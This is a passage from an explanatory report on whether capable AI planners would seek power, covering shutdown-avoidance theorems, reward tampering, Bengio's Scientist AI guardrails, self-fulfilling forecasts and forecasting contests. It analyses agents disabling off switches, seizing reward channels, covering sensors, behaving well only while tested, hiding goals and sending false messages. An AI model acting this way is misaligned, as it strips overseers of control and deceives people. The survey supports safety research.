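*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned instrumental convergence into a mathematical claim. The paper describes an environment as a Markov decision process with finite sets of states and actions, and a transition function like the one in the strict definition of a world model. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward, where a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value close to 1 corresponds to a long horizon.

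They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the most reward that an agent starting from s could collect, and E averages this over many possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to achieve the goals it might have.

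Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average of a single random number. An agent that can settle in either of two rooms will choose the better one, so its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine rooms to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The theorem depends on a counting argument. For example, suppose an agent must either shut down or enter a building with three rooms, where it can settle in any one of them. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so it chooses whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Across all the ways to assign four different rewards to these states, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other three quarters.

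Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually puts an agent in a single state that it can't leave, so for most reward functions an optimal policy avoids shutdown.

The theorem doesn't establish how any particular agent will behave. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021) uses the result to argue that having more choices helps most agents, but states that there is no guarantee for any single optimal policy. An agent that gets its highest reward from shutting down will shut down, regardless of the rearranged versions of its reward function. This is one of Thorstad's main objections. Engineers don't assign rewards to states at random,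 so a count of possible reward functions is weak evidence of which ones they will choose.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one models the environment. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either engineers could make most AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat being in Dreamland as much the same as being shut down. Thorstad finds the second more plausible, and anyone who accepts it can no longer infer much from shutdown being only one state.

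This is a serious problem for the counting argument, but it doesn't affect the off-switch example. An agent that earns a point for each day of work gets nothing in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has, and nothing when it is off. It has a reason to avoid both because its particular goal takes time and it has to be running to pursue it. Many jobs people might want AI systems to do are like this, so the argument for expecting resistance to shutdown is stronger when it is based on those jobs than on random goals.

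Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but don't prove, that over long horizons optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad points out that even a proof that agents avoid shutdown would fall far short of showing that they would take power from humanity.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The original theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can observe the whole state of its environment. Real AI systems do neither. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, therefore extends the argument to a broader class of "retargetable" systems, which can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing their settings, such as their objective. If power makes many more outcomes reachable, most settings will direct such a system towards outcomes that require power. Turner's thesis, *On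 Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this prediction to trained systems, to the extent that what they have learned optimizes the reward they were trained on.

Turner later became much more sceptical about that condition. He wrote that focusing on optimal policies had been a serious error, and that he had been wrong to dismiss a critic who told him so. Reward changes a neural network during training, but the finished network may follow habits that did well in training rather than search for whatever maximizes reward. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan internally and score the results with something like a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is.

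An explicit planner such as LeCun's fits that description closely. Turner's caution therefore gives more reason to doubt that the argument applies to today's language models than to the machines LeCun wants to build. Engineers would still choose the planner's objective deliberately, so the theorem's assumption of random rewards remains unrealistic.

### Taking control of the reward

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to intervene in the process that provides its reward. The argument applies even if the reward is well chosen, because the problem comes from how the agent learns what reward is.

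Suppose a porter enters a score into a computer after every delivery, and the robot learns to plan for high scores. Two explanations fit everything the robot has seen. One is that reward comes from delivering parcels well, and the other is that reward is whatever number the computer holds. Both predict the same scores as long as the porter is honest and the computer works, but they predict different results if the robot changes the number itself. A capable agent has a reason to find out which is right, because if the second is, it could have the highest score all the time.

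If the second explanation is right, the robot's best plan is to take control of the computer and keep it. The robot then has no reason to deliver parcels, but it does have a reason to stop the porter from restoring the old arrangement. Every further precaution that makes this less likely helps the robot, so it continues to have a use for resources. Bengio and colleagues summarise the formal result that, where feasible, tampering with the reward and preserving itself is the optimal strategy for an agent that maximizes reward.

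The conclusion depends on the agent planning to maximize the reward it will receive. A network that only learned good habits from its reward might never consider the computer. A planner like LeCun's scores predicted futures with its current cost function, so it has little reason to rewrite that function. A future in which it no longer avoided collisions would contain more collisions, which the current function would score badly. But if the cost depended on sensor readings, the planner could still lower it by interfering with the sensors. For example, a robot whose cost rises with each person its camera detects nearby could lower that cost by covering the camera.

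In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, Bengio, Russell and two colleagues proposed that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argued that safety tests can't reliably clear such agents, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, and a test that gave the agent a real opportunity to escape would itself be dangerous. The ban targets the long horizon that made disabling the switch worthwhile. How much useful work it would prevent depends on how many jobs need a long horizon. In later work, Carlsmith says that many tasks take too little time to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile, but he also mentions longer ones, such as managing a retirement portfolio and helping a company grow over five years.

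### How strong the incentive would be

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow distinguishes the claim that power is useful for many goals from the claim that superintelligent agents will seek it. In 2024 work, Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found some biases, including one towards choices that leave more options open later, but concluded that they give only weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

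Thorstad reports two of Gallow's reasons for thinking that preferring to have options doesn't amount to preferring to rule the world. First, removing people from power might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to deal with. Second, an agent can be biased towards keeping options open without being biased towards maximizing the chance that they stay open. For example, it might prefer to leave a door unlocked but not take over the building to make sure that nobody else locks it.

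Thorstad adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Anyone who predicts catastrophe therefore has to show that AI systems would seek power to an extreme degree, even if that meant disempowering humanity.

Carlsmith has moved some way towards this view. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he says that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. Whether an AI would seek power depends not just on whether it has some incentive to, but also on how good its best alternative is, what it would have to do to gain power, how likely it is to succeed and what happens to it if it fails.

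In the off-switch example, suppose the agent's attempt to disable the switch might fail, and that its operators would then shut it down at once. Over 30 days, the attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 92%, because an agent that leaves the switch alone can already expect 25.8 of a possible 30 points. Over a year, the threshold falls to about 27%. The operators can therefore protect themselves by making tampering hard, or by making a well-behaved agent less likely to be shut down. They don't have to remove every incentive to seek power, as long as good behaviour remains the better option overall.

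Carlsmith thinks these details drop out of the classic argument because it assumes a superintelligence that could easily take over the world in many different ways. Its chance of failure would be negligible, and if it objected to one method, it could use another. Even a slight preference for having power might then be enough to motivate a takeover. He thinks such an advantage is disturbingly plausible if AI capabilities increase very rapidly, but far from certain. The first superintelligence would appear in a world that already had other powerful AI systems, some of which might be helping people monitor it. Relying on those systems is also risky, because they might cooperate with the superintelligence or stop following instructions.

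Gallow's result and Carlsmith's reply are compatible, because a weak bias towards power matters little when seeking power is difficult and likely to fail, but a great deal when it is easy and almost certain to work. The strength of the case therefore depends on how far a planner's abilities exceed those of everyone who might stop it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed experiments on AI models released up to mid-2025 and consider the theoretical argument "not disconfirmed", partly because the relevant behaviour may appear only in more capable systems.

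### A planner that is unsure of its objective

Russell shares the worry about instrumental goals but thinks a different kind of objective could remove much of it. He proposes building AI systems that aim to satisfy people's preferences without being sure what those preferences are, and that treat human behaviour as evidence about them. For such a system, someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that it may be about to do something that person doesn't want.

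Suppose a robot is considering a shortcut through a laboratory. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the shortcut is fine, which would be worth 10 points to the people it serves, and a 20% chance that it would ruin an experiment, which would cost them 20. If it goes ahead and prevents anyone from stopping it, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

Suppose instead that the robot leaves the switch alone, and a scientist who knows about the experiment stops it whenever the shortcut would do harm. The harmful case now has a value of 0, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot does better by letting the scientist overrule it, even without an added penalty for resisting.

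The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the shortcut is fine, going ahead is worth 9.7 points and leaving the decision to the scientist is worth 9.9. The robot's choice also depends on how reliable it thinks the scientist is. At 80% confidence, it should still defer to a scientist who is wrong almost a third of the time, but at 99% it should override anyone who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. A robot that wrongly became certain of people's preferences would have no reason to defer to a person who sometimes made mistakes, so engineers would have to keep it from ever becoming too confident.

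LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable, whereas Russell would have the planner treat whatever engineers write as evidence of what they want. If a planner treats an immutable cost as the complete and final statement of its goal, it learns nothing about that goal when an engineer tries to switch it off, and only predicts a worse score. Russell's planner would treat the attempt as further evidence of what the engineers want. If they had written the wrong cost, it would then have a reason to accept correction, provided it still considered such a mistake possible.

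## The view that understanding the world is safe and only agency is dangerous

Russell would keep the planner but make it uncertain about its objective, while Yoshua Bengio would leave the objective out. Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no preference about how things turn out. It would have intelligence, but no goal-directedness and very few affordances, the other two components of agency.

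### A world model made of theories

A Scientist AI has a world model and an inference machine. The world model generates causal theories that explain what people have observed, and gives each theory a probability. The inference machine, a neural network, takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses the theories to estimate the probability of Y given X. This world model covers more than a robot's transition function, since its theories can also describe the hidden causes of past events.

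The weight of each theory comes from Bayes' rule:

weight = 2⁻ᴸ × P(data | theory)

L is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, so every extra bit halves the weight. The other factor is the probability of the observations if the theory is true.

Suppose a chemist asks whether a new solvent will catch fire if it stands next to a heater, and two theories fit the laboratory's records. The theory that the solvent is stable takes 20 bits. The theory that its vapour ignites when warm takes 22 bits, which makes its prior weight a quarter as large, but it makes the records twice as probable. The weights are therefore 4 to 2, or probabilities of ⅔ and ⅓. If the solvent is stable, the chance of a fire is 0.1%, and if the vapour ignites, it is 30%. The inference machine should answer

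⅔ × 0.1% + ⅓ × 30% ≈ 10%

Ordinary training often leaves a network with just one theory that fits the data. If that were the more probable theory here, the network would output 0.1%, and the chemist might leave the bottle where it was. Bengio and colleagues want the system to average over all plausible theories so that it doesn't make confident mistakes like this.

Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works usually takes much less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing Go well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games that a computer generated from those rules. Similarly, the world model could generate practice cases for the inference machine, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge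 that this approach has generally worked less well when a system has to learn the rules. Researchers have so far tried the relevant methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

### Removing the goal

The chemist gets the same answer, 10%, whether a fire would be harmful or useful, because only the theories and the records determine the number. The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one answer to the next. Bengio and colleagues think that removing one component of agency would be enough, but they restrict both goals and affordances in case one restriction turns out to be incomplete.

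Human writing is a likely source of unwanted goals in AI systems. People write to persuade, flatter and deceive, and a language model that learns to imitate their text can learn to do the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the system to explain text instead of imitating it. Suppose a bank's chairman writes that his bank is sound. The training data would record that he wrote this, when and where. The system would separately estimate the probability that the bank is sound, since he might have written the same thing because he feared that customers would withdraw their money.

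They call this conversion of the data "contextualization". They specify what it must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also assume, without proof, that a system whose data is mostly people's claims will learn to judge whether those claims are true.

### Why more computing power should make it safer

Bengio and colleagues claim that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to grow instead, because a stronger planner finds more ways to reach its goal. Bengio and colleagues base their claim on the Scientist AI's training objective, which has a single optimum. Given the chemist's theories and records, the right answer is about 10%. Any other number does worse on the objective, so more training moves the system towards 10% and leaves less room for an answer that serves some other purpose. A chatbot that people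 reward for answers they like can score well in many ways, including by flattering them.

The guarantee describes a limit that no real system reaches. With too little computing power, the inference machine might output 3% or 18%. The world model might also never generate the theory that the vapour ignites, and its answer would not reveal the omission. More computation makes both failures less likely, but it can't supply missing evidence. If the laboratory had left its fires out of the records, even a perfectly trained system would underestimate the danger.

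The optimum is also not unique when a question has an impossible premise. The conditional probability of an answer is the probability that the answer and the premise are both true, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise has probability zero, the calculation is 0/0. Every answer then satisfies the objective equally well, and a hidden goal could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, as well as questions with an extremely improbable premise if a wrong answer could do harm.

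### Three uses

Scientists could use a Scientist AI to choose experiments. The chemist gives one theory a probability of ⅔ and the other ⅓, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits. An experiment would remove all of it if the two theories always led to different results, and none if they led to the same result. The system could rank possible experiments by how much uncertainty each would remove on average, and people could decide which to carry out.

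It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. If a laboratory robot planned to put the solvent beside the heater and its operators tolerated at most a 1% chance of fire, the guardrail would block the plan. LeCun's guardrails also depend on predicted harm, but they are part of the planner they restrict. Bengio and colleagues would use a separate system that gains nothing if the plan goes ahead. Where a safety rule is ambiguous, that system would block actions that seem likely to violate any plausible reading of it. They say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way round it. A guardrail for a superintelligent agent would therefore need superhuman understanding.

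The third use is research into whether and how people can build a safe superintelligent agent. Researchers who asked an untrustworthy agent for help might receive a design with a hidden flaw. Bengio and colleagues don't rule out eventually building a safe superintelligent agent, because people may need one to defend themselves against a rogue system.

### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and expects the guardrail to come first, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate parts of the Scientist AI at scale.

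None of the three papers on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 reports a test of a working Scientist AI. The only experiment in them used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off some of its signals or by adding random noise, and then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off signals in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use the disturbance to detect that it is in training. That would be a problem for anyone testing an ordinary language model, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether a Scientist AI would work.

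The rest of the case is theoretical. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the formal safety argument depends on assumptions and that the researchers have proposed experiments to test them.

### Older proposals for oracles

AI safety researchers call a system that only answers questions an oracle, and many of the objections to Scientist AI apply to oracles in general. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because its answers affect what people do.

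Much of the early work started with a fully formed superintelligence and asked how to contain it. The 2026 safety case by Bengio and colleagues instead proposes training the system in isolation from the consequences of its answers, so that it never develops preferences that would give it a reason to escape. The proposal therefore depends more on how the system is trained than on how well it is contained.

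### Goals that emerge in training

Training could produce a network with a goal that nobody gave it. It might answer nearly every question accurately and give false answers only where they helped it reach that goal. Researchers call this network an inner optimizer because it pursues a different objective from the one its developers trained it on.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues replied that a Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and receive no reward for anything that happened in the world. They also argued that a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer than an honest one and therefore less probable. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable, and an elaborate agenda would take many more than ten. This argument is strongest for theories that the system writes out in full. The weights of the inference machine could also contain a goal that nobody could read.

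The 2026 safety case addresses that possibility with a property called consequence invariance, which means that training never favours one version of the predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The definition of R groups possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

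They expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if the guardrail wrongly approves 30 separate steps, and a randomly chosen predictor has a 50% chance of approving each one. If the errors are independent, about one predictor in a billion approves all 30. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then one in a million if training multiplies that share by 1,000, and one in ten if training multiplies it by 100 million.

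The argument therefore depends on the size of C, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be small. Under consequence invariance, they reason, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, through some feature they share with accurate ones. But planning may be such a feature. A system that answers hard questions has to choose which lines of reasoning to follow, and a network that learns to pursue intermediate goals may become better at this. Training for accuracy would then favour some goal-directed networks without rewarding any result in the world. A single hidden goal could also cause all 30 errors at once, in which case they would be far from independent.

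Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal condition on training is hard to verify by watching a system's behavior, but they think developers could design an objective that satisfies it. The proof also doesn't cover catastrophes that one honest mistake could cause.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor with no goals can still influence what it predicts. Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will fail this week. If depositors stay calm, the chance of failure is 2%. If the published figure is above 50%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%. The last column of the table gives the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0.

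| Published forecast | Depositors | Actual chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | stay calm | 2% | 0.0196 |
| 30% | stay calm | 2% | 0.0980 |
| 99% | withdraw their money | 99% | 0.0099 |

Either forecast, 2% or 99%, is correct once the newspaper has published it. The 99% forecast even has the smaller expected error, because a run on the bank makes the outcome almost certain. Developers who compared several versions of the system and kept the one with the best record on published forecasts could therefore end up with a version that starts bank runs, even though nobody gave it a goal involving banks.

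Under consequence-invariant training, developers may compare versions of a system only on the fixed data. They can add later events to a larger dataset for a future system, but they may not use those events to choose among versions of the present one. A company that sold forecasts might find this rule hard to keep, since customers would judge its product by how the published forecasts turned out.

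The rule also doesn't determine which of the two correct forecasts the system should give. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed asking an oracle what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. For this bank, the only correct answer to that question is 2%. In their design, the operators sometimes erase the answer unread and score the oracle only then, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. Bengio and colleagues adopt this kind of question for Scientist AI.

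The remedy stops the system from choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts, but an honest answer can still do damage when people read it. A weaker bank might have a 10% chance of failure and more nervous depositors, who would withdraw their money if they saw a forecast above 5%. The correct answer to the hypothetical question would be 10%, but publishing it would raise the chance of failure to 99%.

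Bengio and colleagues would therefore have another copy of the system check whether releasing the answer would cause harm. The 2026 safety case measures the harm in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the harmful event. Publishing the forecast raises the log-odds of the bank's failure from −2.2 to 4.6. If the operators had set a limit of, say, 0.5, the guardrail would withhold it.

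This assumes that withholding an answer is safe, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always. If the newspaper printed a forecast every Monday, a missing forecast could frighten depositors as much as a pessimistic one.

### Predicting what an agent would write

Suppose someone gives a text predictor the title of a research report from 2040 and asks for the rest. An accurate prediction depends on who would have written the report. By 2040 the most likely author might be an AI system, possibly one with its own goals. The predictor would then produce what that system would write, including any attempts to mislead the reader. Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues discussed this problem in 2023 and considered ways to word the request to make a human author more likely.

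This can happen even if the predictor has no goal. A better world model makes the imitation more convincing because the model includes more detail about how capable agents behave.

Scientist AI avoids part of the problem because people would ask it whether a statement is true, instead of asking it to continue a document. The probability that a safety method works differs from the probability that some author would claim it works, and the protection depends on how well contextualization keeps the two apart. The protection may also be weaker in early products, because Bengio and colleagues plan in the short term to make a guardrail by further training an existing language model, which would already have learned by imitating people.

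The protection doesn't apply when somebody asks what an agent would do. If a user asks which steps a clever thief would take to rob a bank, a truthful answer contains the thief's plan. Bengio and colleagues accept that the risk of instrumental goals could return when people ask the system for plans.

### Turning predictions into actions

A program that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier. If another program plays whichever move gets the highest rating, the two together play chess. The classifier itself hasn't changed, so examining it alone can't show whether it will become part of an agent.

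The same step works for a general predictor. Suppose a software company wants a hospital to renew a contract. It writes a short program that lists possible messages, uses the predictor to estimate each one's chance of success, sends the one with the highest chance, and starts again when the hospital replies.

| Message | Chance of renewal | Chance that a patient comes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The software has a fault, and we will repair it | 45% | 0.1% |
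| We can offer you a discount | 60% | 3% |
| Our tests found no faults | 75% | 4% |

The program sends the hospital a false message that there are no faults, because it compares messages only by the chance of renewal. This can happen even if every probability in the table is accurate. The loop has the same structure as LeCun's planner, with a world model, an objective and a search over actions, and the arguments about instrumental goals also apply to it. If the company asked for the most renewals over ten years, messages that kept the program running would score well.

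Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could build such an agent, deliberately or by accident. Their guardrail would block any action that is too likely to cause harm. If the limit were a 1% probability of harm, it would allow only the honest message. But the company would have to include the guardrail in its program, and Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures can't guarantee this without laws, treaties and secure control over who uses the system. The safety case doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor, although LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions of its own.

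Some critics go further and argue that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers, but people can ignore an oracle that meets its specification more easily than they can thwart an agent. A capable agent is hard to control because it chooses its outputs for their effects, so if people change how they respond, it can change its outputs to get the same result. The predictor doesn't alter its numbers to change the company manager's mind if she reads the table and sends the honest message.

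That advantage may shrink if people stop making their own decisions. A manager who has seen the predictor succeed a thousand times may approve whatever it ranks highest without reading the list. This could lead to passive loss of control even though the predictor has no goals.

### Competition from agents

Even if a Scientist AI stayed passive, it might not prevent other people from building agents. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because those systems have to wait for a person to read each answer and act on it. He also expected agents to become more intelligent, because they can learn which data to collect, calculations to run and experiments to try.

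Scientist AI can partly address the need for experiments by ranking them by how much uncertainty they would remove. But this moves it closer to agency, because somebody then carries out the highest-ranked experiments. A system that tried to gain information by any means might interfere with the instruments that report the results, so Bengio and colleagues would explicitly exclude such tampering. Requiring human approval would also slow the research, especially when a computer could run thousands of experiments in the time it takes a person to check one.

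Bengio and colleagues agree that competition between companies and countries favours more agentic systems. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if non-agentic AI can provide many of the same benefits. It plausibly can for scientific advice, but the case is weaker for work that consists mostly of acting, such as running a warehouse or repairing a computer network during an attack. For those jobs, they propose an agent with a guardrail. The guardrail would delay the agent and block some of its actions, so a competitor could gain speed by switching it off.

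### The danger of knowledge alone

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, objected to this view in 2025. He argued that a deep enough understanding of the world gives people the power to destroy as well as to build, whether or not the system that provides it has any goals. Even a truthful oracle would be dangerous if it gave the wrong person a cheap and simple way to cause a catastrophe.

Bengio and colleagues warn that people could use a Scientist AI to design biological weapons, improve explosives or produce propaganda to manipulate elections. They rely on the guardrail to refuse such requests. In this report's terms, these uses are misuse, because the system does what the user asks, but they are directly relevant to the claim that understanding is safe.

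A guardrail has to deal with questions whose answers have both good and bad uses. A vaccine researcher may need to know which changes would help a virus spread, and someone who wants to start an epidemic needs the same information. A user could also divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them from several accounts. The guardrail in the 2026 safety case can consider earlier questions only if its operators give it a record of them. A guardrail also doesn't help if someone steals the predictor and runs it without one.

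More computing power is less reassuring here than it is for hidden goals. It makes the guardrail more accurate at recognising harmful requests, but it also makes the answers more accurate, and so more useful to anyone who gets past the guardrail.

### What a world model adds to the risk

The claim that understanding the world is safe is therefore too strong. The narrower claim that a world model doesn't logically imply agency still holds. A weather model can forecast a storm without having any preference about the weather. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, simulate agents that move through a T-shaped maze. The agents' beliefs about the maze and their preferences about what they will find there are distinct quantities, which an observer can inspect separately. A theorem addresses the different question of whether a capable agent must contain a world model.

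But a good world model makes an agent much easier to build, because the developer doesn't have to train a system to predict the results of its actions across many situations. The developer only has to add a goal, a way to act and a loop, as the software company did with its short program. LawZero can decide not to add these, but anyone else who can ask the model unlimited questions could still do so.

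## The view that better planning would bring less power than feared

Adding a goal and a loop to a good world model produces an agent, but not necessarily a powerful one. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity, will change society profoundly but over decades, with people in charge. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. Their argument allows for continued AI progress. They think most of what limits an AI system's power lies outside the system, so a better planner would still face those limits.

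### Limits outside the machine

A new technology has an effect only after companies build products with it and people and organisations learn to use them, and each stage takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric motors did little to raise factories' productivity. Productivity rose when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

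Learning about the world also takes time. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours because it could practise against itself inside a computer. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but it took them more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. To learn what a drug does to patients over five years, a system would need people to agree to a trial and would then have to wait for the results.

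A system built from existing data can have flaws that show up only in real use. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool was partly picking up diagnoses that doctors had already made.

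Narayanan and Kapoor applied the same reasoning to AI that improves its own design, writing in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. They don't expect this to lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove bottlenecks in the outside world. The argument is weaker for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results and an AI system can experiment as fast as its hardware allows.

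### How far ahead a planner can see

Some events are hard to predict however good the model is. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is no better than a guess. Suppose the error doubles every five days. An initial error e grows after t days to

e × 2^(t/5)

and the forecast becomes useless once the error passes some threshold. Halving the initial error delays that moment by five days. Making the model 1,000 times more precise delays it by about ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the model sees only about 50 days further.

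| Improvement in initial precision | Extra days of useful forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 |
| 10 times | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 50 |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 |

Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Astronomers, by contrast, can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while even the most precise measurements available help little in predicting a fair lottery. People also make some outcomes unpredictable on purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict even for an excellent forecaster.

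In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent which reliably achieves a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes. They infer that such agents can operate effectively only in "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn these dynamics and plan far ahead. In other domains, nobody can guarantee that an agent will succeed at long tasks. It would have to learn as it went along, no faster than the world responded to its actions. The proof assumes an environment that the agent can observe completely and whose rules never change, and they expect the limits to be tighter in more realistic conditions.

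The theorem limits what anyone can guarantee, so an agent might still do well in a domain it can't model accurately. The limit also applies to humans, who would have to predict the same domain to stop the agent.

### An advantage without perfect foresight

A planner that competes with people only has to predict better than they do. Suppose an investor wins 55% of her even-money bets and stakes a tenth of her money on each. Over 1,000 bets she typically multiplies her money about 150-fold, even though she loses 450 of them. The Hindustan Times reports that one of the developers behind the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck may have played a large part. This kind of advantage also depends on other people continuing to accept the bets, and they may stop once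 they notice that they are losing.

Replanning reduces how far ahead a planner has to predict. If its prediction error doubles every five days and it takes new measurements every day, the error grows by only about 15% between measurements. Without new measurements, the error would grow about a thousandfold in 50 days. The delivery robot also recovered from the locked corridor door by replanning.

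The robot could replan after its mistake, but an agent caught trying to disable its off switch may never get that chance. A secret attempt to take power would probably include several such steps, and the agent would have to predict correctly how people would react to them. It could reduce this risk by taking small steps that it could reverse or explain away. Limits on prediction therefore protect people best when people would notice a failed attempt and respond before the next one.

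### AI in forecasting tournaments

Narayanan and Kapoor tied their view to two predictions. The first was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They reasoned that the amount of computation a machine can do gives it a decisive advantage in chess, but that forecasting needs much less computation. A skilled team should therefore already be close to the irreducible error, the uncertainty that remains after the best use of the available data. They accepted that better data, such as better polls, can lower this error.

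The writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools and training as well as biology, and that the tools can include AI. This reply makes the prediction harder to test, because a team that can consult the best AI forecaster can copy its answers, and the AI could then hardly ever beat the team. The prediction is informative only if "simple automated tools" excludes such systems.

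In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, but that AI could overtake them by mid-2027 on current trends. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants forecast events over about four months, including the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The organisers gave the most points to entrants whose forecasts were closest to the true answer for longest. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

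The result counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best and the cup didn't test forecasts several years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on its ForecastBench test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test used superforecasters' answers from July 2024. Those superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates to their forecasts, although research shows that teams forecast better than individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction specifically mentions teams, and parity with individuals doesn't show that AI can match them.

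Khoja made an opposing forecast in *AI and Its Consequences*, giving a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026. Khoja counted only people working without AI, so both forecasts could come true if AI beats unaided individuals but not well-equipped teams.

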